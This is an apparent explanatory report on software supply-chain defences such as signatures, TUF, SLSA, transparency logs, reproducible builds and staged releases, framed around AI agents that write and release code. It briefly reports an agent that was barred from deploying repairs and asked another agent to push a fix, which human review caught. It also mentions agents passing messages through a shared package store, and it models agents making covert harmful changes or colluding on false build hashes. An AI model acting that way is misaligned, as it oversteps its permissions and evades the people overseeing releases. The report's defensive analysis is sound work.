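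No reviewer saw the change, so a better reviewer would have made no difference. Users noticed it within hours only because Grok's answers were so strange. If the new instructions had slightly altered only its answers to questions about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

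The SolarWinds attackers avoided code review by adding their code during the build, and part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code. Reviewers can also miss changes to settings and data if a company sends only program code for review. Changing a few words in a chatbot's instructions can alter its behaviour for millions of people, so these changes need at least as much checking as a small code fix.

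Clinton describes a case in which an AI agent could have bypassed the normal process. Anthropic uses an agent to investigate faults. It can write documents, post messages and read logs, but it is not allowed to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. The second agent could write code, but its change still needed human review, where Anthropic caught it.

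## Signatures, update frameworks and public logs

If a reviewer accepts a harmful change, it goes through the later stages of the pipeline like any other. Those stages rely on cryptography, which can show that a file is the one the maker released and which account or machine released it. This works well against outsiders who tamper with files on their way to users, but much less well against an AI agent that the maker has authorised to write or release software.

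### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A thermostat that has the correct hash of an update can therefore check a copy from any server, even an untrusted one.

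The thermostat still needs a way to check that the hash came from the maker, and a digital signature provides one. The maker creates two related keys, keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every thermostat. Only someone with the private key can sign a hash, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Small numbers show how this works in RSA, a widely used signature method. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the update's hash is 4. The maker computes 4⁷, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The thermostat computes 16³, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the thermostat rejects the file. An attacker could work out the private key here by factoring 33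 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are too large to factor by any practical published method. Real systems also add safeguards that this example leaves out.

A valid signature proves that a person or program with access to the private key signed this exact file. The signer need not have read the file or even seen the key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to possessing the key. In August 2008 an intruder at the software company Red Hat signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that the key had never left its special hardware, but computers that trusted the key would still accept the signatures as valid. The tampered SolarWinds updates also carried valid signatures.

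Signatures don't show whether a file is current, either. An old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can't forge an update might offer a device the old version instead.

### How The Update Framework divides trust

Samuel and colleagues found that the update systems they examined relied on a single key to sign any given file, so one theft could put every user at risk. Their answer was The Update Framework (TUF), a design that other update systems can adopt. It grew out of the updater for Tor, an anonymity network. The Update Framework's specification divides authority among four main roles, which should have separate keys:

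| Role | What it signs | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for each role | Keep using a stolen key, because the maker could not securely replace it |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the update files | Substitute a different file |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Combine old and new lists that never belonged together |
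| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hide new updates by repeating old answers |

A thermostat using TUF would check for the clock fix as follows:

1. It starts from a root file installed at the factory and fetches any newer ones in order. Each must carry enough signatures from the previous file's root keys as well as from its own, so the maker can replace keys without breaking the chain of trust.
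2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It fetches the snapshot file, makes sure it matches the timestamp file, and checks that none of the version numbers has gone down.
4. It fetches the targets list, makes the same kinds of checks, and finds the size and hash of the new firmware.
5. It downloads no more than the stated size and compares the hash. The size limit stops a malicious server from sending endless data.

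The version numbers prevent a rollback, in which an attacker passes off old software as new. The expiry dates expose a freeze, in which an attacker keeps telling the device that nothing has changed. TUF can't force a hostile network to deliver an update, but if timestamp files expire after a day, the thermostat will detect a problem within a day. Samuel and colleagues warn that this fails if an attacker can change the device's clock. The thermostat's original one-hour error would matter little with a one-day expiry, but an error of several months could make an expired file look valid.

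Each role can also require several signatures. With a threshold of three out of five, an attacker who steals two keys still can't sign anything, and the maker can lose two keys and keep signing. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are stolen is about 0.12%. The benefit disappears if all five keys are on the same computer. Samuel and colleagues expect small organisations with many keys to store them together, so they suggest that even two keys with a threshold of two would help. However, that arrangement has no spare, so losing either key would stop the role from signing.

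Separating the roles limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The timestamp key signs often, so it has to be kept on a connected machine, which makes it the easiest to steal. On its own, it only lets an attacker freeze updates for a limited time. To deliver a malicious update, the attacker would need either the timestamp and snapshot keys plus enough targets keys, or enough root keys to replace all the others. Many projects automate the timestamp and snapshot roles, so in practice the targets keys are the main obstacle.

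TUF also lets the holder of the targets role delegate part of it. In a trial with PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, Samuel and colleagues gave each developer authority over only their own libraries. A thermostat maker could likewise give an AI agent a key that is valid for the time-zone library but not for the firmware.

The TUF specification is still in its first major version. The test files of Morphir, an open-source project that uses TUF, give the version as 1.0.36, according to the project's *Tool release metadata* documentation. TUF has always had an important limit. Samuel and colleagues assumed that a project's internal processes for managing its code were secure, so TUF was not designed to catch a harmful line that an AI agent adds before anyone signs the update.

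### Signed records of each step

Another project, in-toto, covers more of the work before the final signature. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files should pass from one step to the next. Each person or machine then signs a record of the hashes of the files it received and produced. If the test server recorded one version of the thermostat's source code and the build server received another, the hashes would not match and a verifier could reject the result.

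SLSA, the supply-chain standard introduced earlier, uses in-toto's format for provenance. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), such a record also includes the build settings and the hashes of the dependencies. SLSA's *Build*, part of the current version 1.2, defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be incomplete or unsigned | Helps prevent mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
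| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

SLSA notes that level 2 deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. This deterrent is probably much weaker against an AI agent, which has no salary or career to lose.

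The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers' code ran inside TanStack's own release process, so the provenance was cryptographically valid and correctly named the usual source and build process. Several reports described the provenance as level 3, but the build service did not meet that level's isolation requirements. A service that did would have stopped this attack. SLSA acknowledges that level 3 would still not show whether the source code was written with good intentions.

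Both runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure because TanStack's tests had caught a problem, a clue that was available outside the provenance. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

### Signing without a long-lived key

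A programmer who keeps the same signing key for years can lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to an existing account. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes, the signer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate. The signer then signs the file, and a public log called Rekor records the signature and the identity behind it. An automatic release process can do all this under its own identity, without anyone typing a password.

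Many registries combine this with trusted publishing, in which a project registers one release process and the registry accepts uploads from it without a stored key. PyPI (2024) describes the resulting attestation as a signed statement that links a file to its source repository, release process and sometimes the exact version of the source code.

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects on PyPI used trusted publishing, and 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. Use was growing, and by October trusted publishing accounted for more than 25% of files uploaded in a month, according to PyPI (2025).

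Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared five registries using packages that had released at least four versions since April 2024:

| Registry | Language | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 43% of packages had provenance on at least one release |
| PyPI | Python | 40% of packages had an attestation on at least one release |
| crates.io | Rust | 13% of packages had a trusted-publishing record, without a signed attestation |
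| RubyGems | Ruby | 5.9% of releases had a signature of the Sigstore type |
| Maven Central | Java | 0.1% of releases had a signature of the Sigstore type, although every file needs a conventional one |

These figures overstate the registries' coverage, because projects that release often are more likely to automate the process. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, looked at packages more broadly and found such records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 51.4% of popular npm packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. A package that someone installs is therefore more likely to have a signed record than one picked at random, but a program with 80 dependencies will probably include several without one.

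Even where records exist, using them to stop attacks is hard. The installation tool pnpm can refuse a version that has weaker evidence than an earlier one, on the theory that a thief with a stolen password would bypass the usual release process. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule against 4,229 malicious npm versions and found that it would have flagged at most 12.0%, mostly because few of the attacked packages had published such evidence before. The rule also blocked a genuine security fix to semver, a very popular package, because a maintainer had published it by hand.

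Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the rule flagged none of them. These versions are the closest parallel to a harmful release by an authorised AI agent, because the evidence for that release would look just as normal.

### A log with eight entries

Signatures and provenance help only if the right people see them. Someone with a stolen key could sign a harmful update and send it to a single town, and the software's maker might never learn that it existed. A transparency log, which is a public list of updates, makes this harder because a device can refuse any update that isn't on it.

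Checking a long list would be slow if every device had to download all of it. Most such logs therefore use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log has eight entries and the thermostat's clock fix is the third. The log first hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root:

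```
                     root
               /              \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that the clock fix is in the log, the operator sends the thermostat three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The thermostat then does the following:

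1. It hashes the entry for the clock fix to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compares this with the root that the log has signed and published.

A different entry would change h3 and every hash above it. To fake the proof, someone would have to find different data with the same hash, which is not practical.

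The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, so the proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. That is 3 for eight entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take less than a kilobyte, which even a cheap thermostat can handle. A billion entries is realistic. According to Sigstore's *Client statistics*, Rekor was gaining about 20 million a week in late 2025, which would add up to a billion in less than a year.

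The operator provides a consistency proof to show that older entries haven't changed, which an inclusion proof does not show. Suppose an outsider saved the root yesterday, when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56 together. Today the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider combines the first two and checks the result against yesterday's root. They then combine h56 with h78, combine h1234 with the result, and check that against today's root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same and in the same order. If the operator had changed the second entry, h1234 would have changed too, and no set of hashes would fit both roots. Consistency proofs also stay short as the log grows.

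### Why somebody has to watch

A log's cryptographic proofs expose a dishonest operator only if people compare the versions they see. An operator could show the thermostats a version that includes a harmful update and show the maker another that doesn't, and each version would pass its own consistency proofs. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) assumes that a log has enough outside monitoring to catch this, so detection depends heavily on people the design does not control.

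One remedy is to have independent witnesses check each new root for consistency and sign it. A device that requires several witnesses' signatures is much harder to fool with a private version of the log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes building witnessing into the new version of its log, released in October 2025. Sigstore turned witnessing on in the next release, a month later.

A log records harmful updates as well as harmless ones, so someone also has to read the entries. In Certificate Transparency, a similar system for the certificates that identify websites, monitors watch a log for particular names. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* advises software producers to check Rekor for unexpected uses of their identities. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that attackers can hide other traces of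 a compromised release but can't remove its entry from the log. A software maker that gets an alert for a release it didn't make can react within minutes, but the entry may go unread for months if nobody has set up the alert.

Logs are especially useful against selective attacks, which were among the slowest to be discovered in the cases described earlier. If Notepad++ had accepted only updates listed in a public log, the attackers would have had to log their harmful file even if they sent it to just a few users. The entry might have contained only a hash, but the developer would have known that the hash matched no genuine release.

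### When the agent is allowed to release

All these defences are much weaker if the AI agent is an authorised author or can start a release. Suppose it adds a lower frost setting to the clock fix and a reviewer misses the change. The build service records the source correctly, the firmware is signed with the maker's keys, and the log lists it. The monitor alerts the maker to the release, but the maker was expecting it. Every check works correctly, and the thermostats still install the harmful setting.

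Once somebody suspects the update, investigators can use its provenance to trace the firmware to its source code. The source control system shows which account submitted each line, so they can look for other changes from that account and find every firmware version that contains them. The status tracker shows which homes installed those versions. Without these records, a company might have to inspect years of releases by hand.

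In 2024, attackers published harmful versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says trusted publishing and attestations let responders audit the attack during and after it. According to Santos-Grueiro, two of the versions came through the project's own release process and two more through an old upload key that nobody had revoked. A rule that looked for missing attestations would have flagged only the second pair.

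The trail can still end at an account under which a company may run hundreds of agents, so the maker also needs the agents' own logs to find out which model made a change and what instructions it had. The provenance may also be slightly wrong. Some release processes edit the source before building it, and the record then names the version that triggered the process instead of the one that went into the package. Solarin and colleagues found 11 such mismatches among 134 packages that they could not reproduce exactly.

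Recalling an update also takes some care, because thermostats that reject older firmware won't install last month's version. The maker has to release the old code again under a higher version number. This can correct the frost setting within a day, but some pipes may have burst by then.

### A separate human keyholder

A company can prevent AI agents from releasing software alone by requiring a signature or approval from a person whose key the agent cannot use. This only partly removes the first of the four conditions for a covert change, because the agent could still write, test and build the update, but someone outside its control would have to act before the release.

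GitHub, which runs npm, introduced such a step on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how an automatic process can place a finished package in a queue, where it stays until a human maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. A project can restrict its release process to adding packages to this queue. If TanStack had been able to do this, the malicious packages would probably have been held there. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before approving a package, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

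Staged publishing is optional, but GitHub is removing one way to bypass human approval. Some npm access keys let programs publish without the second proof of identity. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that from about January 2027 these keys will only be able to add packages to the queue.

The main drawback is the time people must spend on approvals. Suppose a careful approval takes 15 minutes. A project with 20 releases a month would need five hours, which is easy to justify for software that runs in a million homes. An AI agent that produced a release every hour would need about 180 hours of approvals a month, more than one full-time job. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait until an approver was awake. Small projects may have only one maintainer, so a proposal in Adventures in Nodeland would require a second person's approval only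 for high-impact packages, such as the top 0.1% by downloads.

People will be tempted to save time by approving updates without reviewing them. According to npm's *Staged publishing* instructions, maintainers can approve up to 100 package versions with a single identity check. The instructions tell them to review the details first, but the registry cannot verify that they did. If a keyholder approves whatever the agent submits, the agent can get any file signed, which by Samuel and colleagues' reasoning is the same as having the key.

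The second proof of identity also shows only that someone or something used the right device. An agent working on the maintainer's computer might use a key stored there, so the key should be on separate hardware that requires a physical touch. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that the account that starts a release and the account that approves it should not share weaknesses.

For most companies, the sensible compromise is to require a human keyholder to sign software that can do serious harm, and to bundle less urgent changes into fewer releases so that each gets proper attention. The keyholder should confirm that the company planned the release, that the source is the version reviewers accepted, and that the file in the queue was built from that source. These checks are more useful than repeating the whole code review. The first two take a few minutes, but the third requires rebuilding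 the program.

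## Rebuilding a program to check what was shipped

A keyholder who approves the thermostat's clock fix can read its source code, but the thermostat runs the firmware image that a build server made from that code. Few people can read a compiled program the way a programmer reads source code. An intruder who controls the build server can add harmful code during the build even if the source is clean, as happened with SolarWinds' Orion. The most direct way to detect this is to build the program again on another machine and compare the two files.

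### Comparing hashes from several builders

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe how this works when many people can get the source. For the clock fix, it would go as follows:

1. The maker publishes the source code and a list of the exact tools and dependencies it used.
2. Several organisations build the firmware on their own machines, and each publishes the hash of its result.
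3. Before installing the update, the thermostat computes the hash of the file it has downloaded and compares it with the published ones. It rejects the file if they differ.

Suppose the maker's file has a hash beginning 7c1e, but four outside builders all get one beginning a93f. Then someone has probably tampered with the maker's build server or with the file on its way to users. If the builders disagree among themselves, Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest trusting the hash that more than half of them report. An attacker would then have to take over at least half of the builders as well.

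A single rebuild on a separate machine could have exposed the SolarWinds tampering in 2020, if Orion's build was reproducible. A rebuild would probably not have exposed the tampering with M.E.Doc, because the attackers seem to have changed its source code.

Outsiders can rebuild a program only if they have its source code, and most thermostat makers keep theirs secret. Such a company could give its code to one or two outside firms under contract and let them publish the hashes. Another option is Kettle, a build system that Arko and Asad presented in May. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates most of this work, Kettle runs the build in a protected area of a processor, and the chip signs a record of the source and the result. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the build server.

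### Why honest builds differ

Building the same source twice often produces two different files even if nobody has tampered with anything. If the build writes the date into the firmware, Monday's copy differs from Tuesday's, and so do their hashes. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe the usual causes and cures:

| Cause | How it changes the file | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build records the current date or time | Leave it out, or use the date of the last change to the source |
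| Build location | The file contains the name of the folder where the build took place | Record locations relative to the project's own folder |
| File order | The operating system lists the source files in an arbitrary order | Sort the list first |
| Archive details | The package records the name of the user who built it | Use the same fixed values everywhere |
| Randomness | Tasks that run in parallel finish in a different order each time | Sort the results, or fix the starting value of any random numbers |
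| Leftover memory | Unused parts of the file contain whatever was in memory | Fill them with zeros |

Timestamps are by far the biggest reason that rebuilding a package doesn't produce an identical copy. Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems in a 2025 study, which the blog post *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) summarises. Timestamps caused 87.7% of the failures on PyPI, 92.4% on Maven and 97.1% on RubyGems. Setting a fixed date raised the share of identical packages from 2.1% to 92.6% on Maven and from 0% to 97.1% on RubyGems. Small repairs to PyPI's packaging tools raised its share from 12.2% to 98%. The packages that still failed ran their own code during the build, for example to read the clock, so only their authors could fix them.

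Packing the same files twice gave identical results for every npm package in the study, because npm's tools write fixed values into the archive. This does not show that the packages people download from npm match their public source code.

### How much software passes

When Debian's developers first rebuilt its packages in 2013, 24% came out identical. Debian now checks for identical results in two ways. One test system builds each package twice under different conditions, for instance with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. This is good at finding builds whose output changes with the conditions, but both copies come from test machines, so it would miss harmful code added by the official build server. A newer service rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes and compares the results with the official files. Reproducible Builds points out that only this kind of test can reveal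 a compromised build system.

Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gave the latest results of the newer service in May. The table sets those for ordinary PCs beside figures for other systems:

| Software | What the testers rebuilt | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release | Official packages | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release | Official packages | 95.6% |
| Security updates for the current release | Official packages | 82.7% |
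| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | 3,319 source packages | 99.5% |
| Nix | More than 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| F-Droid (Android apps) | 18,904 app versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
| PyPI | Popular releases, with two different tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker (ready-to-run software images) | Images from a sample of 2,000 projects | 2.7% of those that could be built |

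The SUSE figure comes from the July 2025 report by Reproducible Builds (2025), and Malka and Engelen (2026) cite the Nix figure in *Lila*. The Docker result comes from a study by Solarin in the February report by Reproducible Builds (2026). Better settings raised that result to about 21%.

The low figure for Debian's security updates matters because people install those updates quickly and with little suspicion. The figure comes from a small sample, in which 15 source packages failed.

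The F-Droid result shows why it is better to rebuild early. According to the July report by Reproducible Builds (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues could still build 83% of the app versions, and 94% of those matched. Most of the failed builds needed a dependency that was no longer available. Investigators who first suspect an update years after its release might therefore be unable to rebuild it, unless someone has kept copies of everything needed to build it.

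On PyPI, many of the differences are harmless. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ignores differences that should not affect what a package does. When the rebuild used equivalent source code, the tool matched 60.2% of one rebuilding service's packages and 78.9% of the other's. This makes checking far more practical, but somebody has to write the rules for which differences are harmless, and a mistake in them could let a harmful one through.

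### Who does the rebuilding

Very few organisations rebuild other people's software and publish the results. Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Debian Wiki's *puclic/known rebuilderd instances* lists five operators for Debian, four of them with a public address. Levsen, who runs the best-known rebuilder, appealed for more so that people would not have to put all their trust in one person.

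Most users' computers don't check the rebuilders' results. In November 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announced an experimental tool that does. Users choose which rebuilders they trust and how many must confirm a package before their computer installs it, for example three out of five. The computer checks the separate results itself. *User verification* (Reproducible Builds) notes that a single signature from the software's maker declaring a package reproducible would be no improvement, since users would still be trusting one party.

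The tool needs a list of exceptions, because nobody can yet run a practical Debian or Arch computer on reproducible packages alone. kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example of a package that may need an exception. The kernel controls everything else on the machine, so exempting it would leave a serious gap.

Phone apps are harder to check. Lamb and Zacchiroli found that the major app stores, apart from F-Droid, hid the hashes of their files from users. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

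### What happens after a mismatch

Comparing hashes shows that two files differ but not where. Developers usually use diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files, translates their contents into readable form and displays the differences. Someone then has to work out what caused the differences.

A mismatch often has a mundane cause. In May a user found that their rebuild of grep, a common text-search tool, did not match, although an Arch rebuilder had reported a match. The build downloaded translations from the internet, so its result could depend on the day. Occasionally a mismatch exposes a security problem. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe GBrowse, a genome viewer whose build generated a secret key. The key differed between two test builds, and developers realised that everyone who installed the same package shared one key. The fix was to create the key on each user's machine.

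In Levsen's results for Debian's next release, 512 source packages failed to match on ordinary PCs. Levsen says the common reasons are timestamps and build locations, but that there might be backdoors among the rest. One harmful package would be hard to notice among hundreds that fail for innocent reasons, but a package that matched last month and fails today is much more suspicious.

In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced on 10 May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks a new package from entering testing, its pre-release system, if nobody can reproduce it. It also blocks an update that nobody can reproduce if the previous version was reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for an exception. Packages that were already failing can stay for now. The rule should stop some tampered builds before they reach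 the stable release that most cautious users run.

### Finding the right source

A rebuild also has to start from the right source code. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from its tampered release files, which differed from the public source, would have reproduced the backdoor and reported a match.

Orig-check, a service by the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum, tries to regenerate the source archives that Debian receives from other projects, according to the December report from Reproducible Builds (2025). Another of his services, Debaudit, checks whether Debian's own source packages are faithful to their origin, according to a project report reposted on longform.social.

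Finding the source version a package was built from can take a lot of work. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 popular PyPI packages, in research summarised in the July report by Reproducible Builds. Programmers normally label the source version they release, and these labels seemed to work for 85% of the packages. For the rest, an auditor would have had to search more than 10.3 million saved changes. The researchers reduced that number to fewer than 65,000 by comparing the contents of the files instead.

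### Thompson's question

Debian's rebuilders recreate the original build environment, including the version of the compiler, which translates source code into a program a machine can run. If that compiler secretly added harmful code to the programs it produced, every rebuilder would get the same harmful file, and all their hashes would match.

The computer scientist Ken Thompson made this problem famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asked how far to trust a claim that a program contains no hidden harmful code, and suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote it. Checking source code, however carefully, cannot protect users from untrustworthy tools. Karger and Schell had described the danger ten years earlier in a security review of the Multics operating system.

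Reading the compiler's source code doesn't prove that the compiler is safe either. People normally build a new compiler with an older one, so a harmful compiler could corrupt its successors even if all of their source code was clean.

### Diverse double-compiling

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a test for this, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The test uses a second compiler, T, with a different origin from the suspect compiler, A. The tester also needs the source code for A and for A's parent, the compiler that supposedly built A. The parent is often an older version of A.

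Before the test, Wheeler recommends rebuilding A in the way its maker claims to have built it. If the result differs from A, the tester probably has the wrong settings or incomplete records and should sort that out first. A harmful compiler could pass this check, so the test itself is still necessary:

1. In the first round, T compiles the parent's source code. The result is a new copy of the parent that A's maker had no part in building.
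2. In the second round, this new copy compiles A's source code.
3. The tester compares the result with A, bit for bit.

The two final files can match even though two compilers almost never turn the same source into the same file. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers would turn it into two different files, but both files would print 4. In the same way, the new copy of the parent differs from the maker's copy but should behave identically. The parent is itself a compiler, so both copies should produce the same file from A's source code. If the maker's copy had secretly added something to A, the tester's version of A wouldn't contain it and the comparison would fail.

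Wheeler proved that a match means A corresponds to its source code, under certain assumptions. The main practical ones are:

- T, the computers and the comparison tool contain nothing hidden that would affect this test. T may misbehave elsewhere.
- T handles the programming language in the way the parent's source code requires.
- The parent compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

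A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, but the cause may not be malicious. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. In the trial with tcc, a small compiler, the mismatch came from an ordinary defect in how tcc handled certain numbers. A match doesn't show that A is harmless, so someone still has to review the source code of A and its parent.

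T has to compile only one program correctly, so it can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to inspect. Its owner could even keep it secret so that an attacker couldn't prepare for it. Using T for everything would be worse than using it as a check, because an attacker would then need to corrupt only T. Repeating the test with other compilers gives more confidence, since an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

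One objection is that two compilers might share a mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler accepts this but argues that it matters little here, because the test is meant to detect deliberate corruption, and two independent teams are extremely unlikely to produce the same elaborate corruption by accident. This is a good answer as long as the teams are independent.

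### Starting from a very small program

Bootstrapping reduces the number of ready-made tools people must trust. Builders start with a tiny program and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source code, then use that tool to build the next, until they have a full modern compiler.

In 2021 Lamb and Zacchiroli reported that a starting program of about 6 kilobytes was enough to begin a chain leading through tcc to GCC, and from there to nearly all other tools. The starting program is still untrusted code, but written out as hexadecimal digits it comes to about 12,000 characters, or a few printed pages. A specialist could check that by hand, which nobody could do with a whole modern compiler in the same form.

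A newer project, pnut, is a C compiler that Laurent Huberdeau presented in a master's thesis announced in February. It can build itself and tcc from human-readable source files using any standard shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Because many shells exist, several people could start from different ones and compare their results. The shell, operating system and processor could still be harmful, but an attacker would have to corrupt all the different versions people used in the same way.

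Debian's rebuilders rely on existing compiled tools, so they do not go this far. A developer of StageX, a much smaller Linux distribution, writes in the Hacker News thread *Debian must ship reproducible packages* that StageX builds everything from source in this way. Several maintainers must also sign matching builds made on their own hardware before each release. Another commenter replied that Debian's installer alone has more code than StageX, which helps explain why Debian hasn't done the same.

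### When AI runs the builders

Rebuilding works just as well against an AI agent as against a human intruder. If an agent that controlled the thermostat maker's build server changed the frost setting there, an outside builder would get a different hash. Nobody would have to guess the agent's intentions or read its reasoning.

This depends on the builders being independent. docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* says users must trust that no group of rebuilders large enough to reach the threshold will collude. Five unconnected organisations could reasonably meet that condition. But if all five let the same AI model run their servers, the model's copies might make the same harmful change or report the same false hash. They might not need to communicate to do this, although OpenAI's agents showed in July that agents can pass messages through a shared package store.

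As with five signing keys and a threshold of three, an attacker must compromise at least three of the five builders. If each builder has an independent 5% risk of being compromised, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.12%. If one AI system with the same 5% risk runs all five, the chance is 5%, more than 40 times higher. Adding 20 more builders run by the same system wouldn't reduce it.

The same problem weakens Wheeler's answer about shared mistakes. Two teams are unlikely to invent the same corruption by accident, but one AI system that had written both compilers could put it in both on purpose. Wheeler suggests using compilers from different periods, which could be especially useful here. A compiler stored on a read-only disc before AI agents wrote software cannot contain anything an agent added. But it would need to compile the parent's source code, which may use newer language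 features.

Even without AI, today's rebuilders are less independent than their number suggests. The ones Levsen counted for Debian, Arch and Fedora all run the same program, rebuilderd, so a fault or a tampered update in it could affect them all.

A short, fixed script can rebuild a program and compare two hashes, so at least one builder could keep AI agents off its machines altogether. Other builders could use models from different companies and tools written by different people. None of this would help if the lower frost setting was already in the source code that reviewers accepted.

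## Watching software and AI agents after release

If every check misses a lowered frost setting and thermostats install it, the maker can discover the problem only from what happens afterward. It can watch the thermostats running the new version and the AI agents that write and release its software.

### Releasing to a few machines first

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group of machines and compares them with machines that still run the old version. For the clock fix, this might go as follows:

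1. The maker installs the new version on thermostats in its own offices and in employees' homes.
2. It sends the update to 1,000 customers chosen at random, and picks another 1,000 who keep the old version for now.
3. For a week it compares the two groups' restarts, battery use, error reports, hours of heating and calls to customer service.
4. If the groups look alike, it extends the release to 10,000 homes, then 100,000, then everyone. If they differ, it stops and puts the old software back.

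The second group matters because the weather might change during the trial. Every home uses more heating in a cold week, and a maker that looked only at homes with the new version might blame the update for the increase.

With a staged release, a software maker can stop harm before anyone knows its cause. If batteries drain faster in the first 1,000 homes to receive an update, the maker can withdraw it without knowing which line of code is responsible or whether the fault was deliberate.

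### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what can happen without a staged release. The company released new versions of its security program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small data files that specified which new attack techniques the program should look for, and these didn't go through the same stages. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes the files as configuration data, not code.

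CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why earlier tests missed the fault. The file format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In the tests and in four earlier releases, the 21st field was set to accept anything, so the program never had to look up a value. One of the new entries required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed as if the program supplied 21 values.

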